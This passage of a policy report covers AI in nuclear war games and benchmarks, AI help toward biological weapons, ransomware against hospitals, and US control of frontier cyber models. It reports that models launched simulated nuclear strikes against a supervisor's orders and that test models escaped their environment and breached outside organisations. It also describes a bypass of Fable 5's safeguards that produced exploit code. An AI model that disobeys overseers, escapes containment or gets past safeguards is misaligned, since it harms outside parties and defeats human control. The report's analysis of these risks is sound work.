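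The rules also reward escalation. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead wins outright. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't count against a player. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so Gemini did roughly what the briefing suggested. Still, no model used any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

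The finding about deadlines is more useful than the totals. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it lost all four of its games against other models. When games ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight and reached 450 or higher in every one. Real crises have deadlines, so a model that seems restrained in tests without them might give very different advice in an emergency. However, the deadline may not be the whole cause, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario and some of those scenarios also threatened the country's survival.

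### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A benchmark that CSIS and Scale AI published in August 2026 avoids some of these problems, because it has no winner and no territory to gain. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Two international relations specialists wrote them, drawing on research about past crises. The scenarios cover four subjects:

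- how far to escalate in a crisis (76 scenarios)
- whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement (25)
- how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme (25)
- whether to seek nuclear weapons (25)

In each crisis scenario, the model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states. It can recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 questions. They asked each of eight models every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

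All eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM), both from Chinese models. Random guessing would give 40 per cent, since two of the five options are nuclear, so all eight models chose nuclear options less often than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent).

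The nuclear share varied widely by country. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may be reasonable, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the differences could also come from the training data about North Korea, and the benchmark can't separate these explanations.

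Changes in wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the two sentences increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

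Models also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers repeated a question. The table gives the share of crisis questions on which each model gave the same answer all five times, and the share on which it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

| Model | All five answers identical | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
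| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Someone who asks a model a question only once can't see that its answers vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a certain question. A single officer who asks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting a different answer, but if ten officers ask separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will be advised to make a nuclear threat. Consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained, as Gemini's results show.

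Caution in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects either. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time. These figures probably make the models look more hostile to arms control than they are, because the models could only cooperate or refuse. When the researchers repeated a few questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. All eight models almost always advised against a country seeking nuclear weapons.

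Jensen and colleagues have no human responses to compare with the models' answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model that picks a nuclear option 23 per cent of the time is more hawkish than a group of generals.

### How much depends on the instructions

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a game in which launching is always the winning move. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. It is the last turn, and the country can destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expect to win and did not mention civilians. Each combination of model, situation and language was run 30 times. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was going to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but did so in 90 per cent of runs when launching was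 the only way to avoid defeat.

The language a model reasoned in could change its choice. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to think in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to think in English, more than double the rate without that instruction, and in 37 per cent when told to think in Japanese.

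GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, fixed deadline | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Launched in every run |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The measures aren't strictly comparable, since a model has more chances to escalate in a long game than in a single question. Even so, the gap is so wide that it's hard to describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without saying what the test told it to do. The results also may not hold for newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which none of these studies tested.

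Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as good news. They reran the peaceful version of the 2024 game with a small model from the French company Mistral. In one variant, they added fewer than 50 words of instructions to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear strikes fell from about six across ten runs to none. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result is a good argument against banning the models because of their default behaviour. But a few careless words could presumably make a model escalate more, and an officer writing a request in the middle of a crisis might not notice that the wording was careless.

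League and Dawson (2026) found less escalation than they expected. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. At first the players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, so the researchers raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

### From war games to staff work

These simulations do not show that AI is about to start a nuclear war. Developers did not build these models for military command, and researchers, not governments, wrote the instructions. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. No public evidence shows that any state lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. A model may also treat an obvious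 game as a game, as people do when they sacrifice armies on a board. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but a model might still recognise that the scenario was artificial.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Such disobedience would be worrying even in a simulation, and it matters more for AI agents than for models that only write advice.

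The main reply to the sceptics is that advice can be dangerous too. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already help shape human strategists' discussions. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at the American military headquarters for Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer might pass on three of its suggestions, a general might keep one, and the president might never learn that a model proposed it.

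The benchmark's results matter most in this kind of work. A model that almost never recommends nuclear use but often recommends nuclear threats could help make threats seem normal, as Jensen and colleagues warn. Models could also mislead officers in training. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates AI as the opponent in a war game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If such an opponent escalated more readily than a real government would, officers might learn to expect too much escalation.

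### Testing officers with and without AI advice

Researchers would learn more about this danger by testing people than by running another game between models. They could adapt the comparison of warning crews described earlier, giving trained officers ten minutes for each of the benchmark's crisis scenarios and showing some of them a model's recommendation first. Because the models are inconsistent, researchers could take two real answers from the same model to the same question, and show one group the answer recommending a nuclear threat and another group the answer recommending restraint.

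Suppose 12 per cent of officers chose a nuclear threat when deciding alone, 11 per cent after seeing the model's restrained answer and 30 per cent after seeing its nuclear one. Random variation in the model's answers would then be changing military advice. If all three figures were about 12 per cent, the models' tendencies would matter much less. Repeating the test with two minutes instead of ten would show whether officers trust the model more when they have less time to think.

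The studies above did not test this. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested models without human decision-makers, and the 48 teams of experts in the 2024 game never saw what the models chose. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research study people and models working together and collect experts' answers to their scenarios. Armed forces may have run such trials without publishing the results.

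## Biological weapons, hospitals and public health

Officials fear that an AI model might help someone make a weapon that spreads disease, so they want experimental evidence of what AI helps people do. In 2025 researchers gave AI to some novices in a laboratory and not to others, then compared what the two groups could do. Nobody has published a similar test of how AI advice changes officers' nuclear decisions. Officials also worry about hospitals, which criminals were disrupting long before they had AI.

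### What governments have said about biological attack

The first detailed American statement came from the Department of Homeland Security. It sent President Biden a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in April 2024 and released the findings that June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's warning that AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping hostile people plan and carry out CBRN attacks. The department attributed part of the risk to gaps in existing rules for biological and chemical security.

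Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that getting into a laboratory was still an obstacle for attackers. But the Department of Homeland Security noted that cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. The department also expected AI to help defenders.

President Trump revoked the order behind that report, but his administration shares the concern. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens, and biosecurity is one of the three risks named in CAISI's mission. Britain gave chemical and biological weapons as a main reason for its AI Security Institute's work when it renamed the institute in February 2025. That December the institute reported that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult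 laboratory task as novices with only the internet. Neither government seems to have published an estimate of how likely an AI-aided attack is.

### Help for novices and help for experts

Officials distinguish between a novice who wants to make an existing biological weapon but lacks the training, and an expert, probably with a state's money, who wants to make something new and worse. There are far more novices, but an expert could probably do much more damage.

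A novice's main difficulty is practical skill. Biologists learn much of their work by doing it beside someone experienced, and they often can't explain how they know something has gone wrong. Specialists call this tacit knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack failed. An AI model that could look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain the mistake might have helped the cult, while one that could only repeat textbook material would not have solved the problem.

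The same AI model may be more useful to experts than to novices. Experts already have the hands-on skill, but they are short of time and of colleagues who know some narrow subject extremely well. They can also tell when a model is wrong, which novices often can't.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first took a four-hour course in using AI. Participants could then attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

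The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

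Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

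Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it is good evidence against a transformative one.

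Other measures do suggest a moderate benefit.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant |
| Steps on which the group got further | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Exploratory |

People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

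The participants' accounts fit the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. The models gave decent step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for another core task. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI came to think less of it, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

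The trial was easier than real life because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process. But it may understate what AI can do, because two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph and a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

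The models are the biggest limitation. Participants used those available in the summer of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with the safety filters turned off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. These models were old by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model long before anyone could run such a trial on it. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, which might be worse than any that exist.

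Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model had several weaknesses that limited how well it could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

In November the company judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the biology scenario said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reading the literature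 and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. In an outside review of the decision on the earlier Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended heavily on exercises with human participants. These are slow to run, while new models come out every couple of months.

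Anthropic used to describe its CB-2 threshold in terms of helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach. The change also explains why Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet still placed it below CB-2. People who hear that a model "has not crossed the threshold" could easily miss that it can still help such actors a great deal without replacing the specialists they need.

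### How the trial and the thresholds fit together

The trial found no clear gain for novices, while Anthropic treats its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Both can be right, most obviously because the models they concern are more than a year apart.

They also address different questions. The trial measured AI's average effect on ordinary students. A company setting safeguards has to ask whether it can rule out serious help to anyone, including the most persistent user in a thousand, and it takes precautions if it can't. In its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and added stronger safeguards. Opus 4 was later one of the models in the trial, where AI made no clear difference to the main result. The precaution was still reasonable, because the trial had not yet begun and could not have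 excluded a moderate effect.

Finally, the tests measure different stages of the work. The AI Security Institute's fivefold gain was in writing plans, and most company tests likewise examine what a model knows or what people write with its help. In the laboratory trial, people also had to carry out the work. If AI triples the number of people who have a workable plan, but only one in 20 of them can carry it out, the number who succeed also triples, from a very low level. If the people who needed AI to write the plan are also the least skilled at laboratory work, the number who succeed rises by much less.

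Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025 were well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse Mythos 5.

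### A larger trial with current models

The obvious next step is to repeat the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 and enough participants to detect an effect. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. This would be expensive, though it would cost far less than training a frontier model. Researchers could recruit fewer people if they allowed more time, so that more participants finished.

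A third group should have some practical training, such as graduate students in biology. If AI helped them much more than it helped beginners, officials would know that the need for practical skill still protects against novices but not against people with some training. If beginners with AI did as well as trained students without it, lack of skill would no longer be much of a barrier, though an attacker would still need a laboratory.

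The evidence on how much AI helps experts lacks a comparison group. Anthropic's participants said the task was impossible without the model, but people are poor judges of what they could have done without it. Expert teams without the model could attempt the same harmless task in the same time, and graders who didn't know which teams had used AI could score all the results. CAISI's draft guide on measuring uplift may eventually make such tests comparable between companies. Governments might have good reason to keep the most worrying results secret, so the public could learn less than officials do.

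### Scientists who got around the blocks

Some evidence also comes from real users. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. All involved working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them meant harm. Their work could equally have led to vaccines, treatments or ways to recognise a dangerous outbreak early.

In one case, a resale platform gave dozens of life scientists, some associated with military institutions, access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic closed the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The platform then used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse. In another case, a reseller's customer got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

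Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the cases before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not go that far, arguing that intent can be impossible to see from outside, and sometimes from inside. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

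The cases provide little evidence about uplift, because these people were already experts and much of the help was with planning and writing. They show that a determined customer can go elsewhere when one company's model refuses.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in filtering that the company disclosed in August. Filters also get in the way of honest biologists. That month Anthropic cut the biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring riskier fields such as virology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Outsiders can now follow some of these changes. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology questions. In early November one Anthropic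 model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

If one AI model refuses a request, the user can try another, so officials also want a check at the point where a plan needs physical materials. Companies make DNA to order for researchers worldwide. Those that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

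Screening orders for synthetic DNA works badly if some companies don't do it, because an attacker will look for one of those. The Biden administration published a framework in 2024 that told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and asked companies to share information about suspicious customers. As of late 2026, screening in the United States still appears to be largely voluntary. Britain's guidance, issued in October 2024, is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

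Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. They warned the software's makers before publishing. An update caught most of the redesigned proteins but missed about 3 per cent of those most likely to work. The researchers tested this only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

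### What ransomware does to patients

Ransomware is a much more ordinary threat to hospitals, and people have already died as a result. When it locks a hospital's computers, doctors can't open patients' records, laboratories can't send results, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. A study published in 2022 found that 44.4 per cent of ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations had disrupted care, according to the Journal of AHIMA.

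The same journal cites a 2026 study in the *American Economic Journal* that found that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already admitted when an attack began. If the study had included patients who arrived later, the death rate could have changed just because ambulances took the sickest to other hospitals.

If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, a 36 per cent increase raises that to about 4 in 100. In a hospital with 300 patients when an attack began, about three more would die than usual. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 patients in Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The total must be higher, because the estimate left out everyone with other insurance.

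Individual deaths are much harder to attribute to a cyberattack. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital later concluded that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

A cyberattack on one hospital also strains its neighbours. When ransomware hit a hospital group in San Diego in 2021, two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked saw about 15 per cent more patients a day, and many more suspected strokes. Suppose five hospitals each see 100 emergencies a day and can manage 125. If one closes, the other four can just cope, but if two close, the remaining three each face about 167. An attacker who could hit several hospitals at once, or a supplier they share, would therefore do disproportionate harm.

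### Has AI made attacks on hospitals worse?

AI could make simultaneous attacks more likely by letting one gang handle many victims. Hospitals tend to patch software slowly and can't easily refuse to pay a ransom. The American Hospital Association (2026) lists AI-generated and AI-assisted attacks among the year's top three cyber risks for its members.

So far there is little evidence that AI has helped attackers disrupt patient care, and there seems to be no public case from 2026 in which investigators found that it had. The 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude had healthcare providers among its victims, but the criminal stole data and did not lock any systems. In late June 2026 an AI agent ran most of a ransomware attack, from the first scouting to the ransom note, which the security company Sysdig believes was a first. CyberScoop reports that the agent did not carry out every step itself,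 and Sysdig has not said that the victim was a hospital.

That may be partly because hospitals want their systems back and have little reason to pay for an investigation into how the gang wrote its code. Health authorities could still look for signs that AI is making a difference, such as more attacks per year, a shorter time between break-in and lockout, and more hospitals in one region losing their systems at the same time.

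The remedies are the same with or without AI. Around the start of 2025, the US health department proposed rules that would make hospitals encrypt patient data, use stronger logins and plan to restore vital systems within 72 hours. In July 2025, Britain said it intended to ban public bodies, including the National Health Service, from paying ransoms. A ban might make hospitals less attractive to criminals, but a hospital that can't pay has to be able to work on paper until its own staff restore the computers.

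## Whether to restrict the strongest models or spread them to defenders

An AI model that finds software flaws would help a hospital that is slow to patch its systems, but it would also help a gang that wants to attack the hospital. Governments and AI companies therefore have to decide who gets the strongest models first and how long everyone else should wait. Between April and July 2026, the United States went from letting a private company choose who got access to imposing an export ban, then mostly returned to the earlier arrangement.

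### Project Glasswing and the June order

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, it gave selected security researchers and organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It later expanded the programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

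The Pentagon had moved in February to cut off Anthropic, and was arguing in court that using the company's tools threatened national security. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the strongest models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can let agencies examine it for up to 30 days before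 other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no compulsory licence.

Trump also used the order to spread AI to defenders. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to check reported flaws and decide which patches should go out first.

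### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

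Because the two versions share the same underlying model, anyone who found a general way past Fable 5's safeguards would more or less have Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence to let any foreigner use either version, inside or outside the United States. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

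The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from any company. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

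The shutdown also affected American defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack government networks to test them, had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The same official said Senator Warner had misunderstood General Rudd's account of the tests on classified systems, which supports the less alarming reading of that dispute.

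| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, DW reported. Anthropic's model was therefore on sale under conditions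 that the government could enforce through export law, within a month of an order that ruled out licensing.

The bypass seems to have given attackers nothing new. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Officials could still fairly say that they had to decide before anyone had done most of this work, and that a narrow bypass may lead to a broad one. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

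### The experts' letter and the companies' letter

While the models were offline, more than 100 security experts asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to restore them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. The experts argued that the bypass only let people review code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do the same, according to SC Media. They also called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly, the Associated Press reported.

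These arguments are in tension. If the Mythos models are "not uniquely good", as the experts wrote, defenders could have switched to other tools for 18 days without losing much. Anthropic disagrees, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The experts' case is stronger as a complaint about unpredictability, because a security team can't build its work around a tool that may suddenly become unavailable.

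On 27 August OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter from more than 100 companies. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard signed it, according to The Irish Times. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," the companies wrote. They asked governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and to speed up programmes that give vetted defenders access to the strongest models. They asked AI companies for model access, funding, training and hands-on help.

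Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they would profit from much of what they recommend. But they asked for "trusted access", which is much closer to an enlarged Project Glasswing than to open release. They also advised organisations to use cheaper models for most of the work and save the strongest ones for the hardest problems. If that advice is right, a small waterworks may not need Mythos.

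The letter followed several cases in which AI models had attacked outsiders during tests. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that in July two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. According to The Irish Times, they took more than 17,000 separate actions. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that a Claude model had breached three organisations. Limits on which customers can use a model do not prevent such cases, because the developer itself is running the model.

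### What the government tests

CAISI and the NSA divide the testing roughly by classification. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and has examined safeguards as well as capabilities. The June order assigned the classified tests of hacking ability to a group of agencies and let the NSA's director decide which models are "covered". That label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify.

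Outsiders know little about how the voluntary tests work. The White House finished the framework on 3 August but did not release it or disclose what the tests measure or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

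CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The White House recently had CAISI officials start reporting informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An evaluator that answers to politicians may find it harder to report bad results about a favoured company, or good results about one the president dislikes. No public evidence shows that this has happened at CAISI.

In December VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The administration had also reportedly asked companies to pause encryption research, which intelligence officials feared China might steal. It was unclear whether every company had complied. Two days after VandeHei's report, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei attributed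 the request to the Trump administration in general, so both accounts could be true if another office made it.

VandeHei approves of this quiet cooperation, and there is some justification for keeping ways to break encryption secret. It is harder to justify concealing how many models are held back and, in general terms, why. Without that information, companies can't tell what will get a model stopped, and the public can't judge whether the government is too strict or too lenient.

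### The task force

In the week before 4 October, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. He then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the other members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

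The Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force is concentrating on using existing law to make the companies behave responsibly. On 3 December its leaders and the companies set deadlines for four goals in the accord, and the companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, but since June every company has known that the government can use export controls.

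VandeHei thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton partly because the director oversees the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only agency with the skill and staff to test the top models thoroughly. The choice puts policy close to the expertise, but it also gives influence to agencies that spy by exploiting other countries' software and might prefer to leave some flaws unfixed. CISA, whose job is purely defensive, has been missing from public discussion of the task force.

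### The best case for each policy

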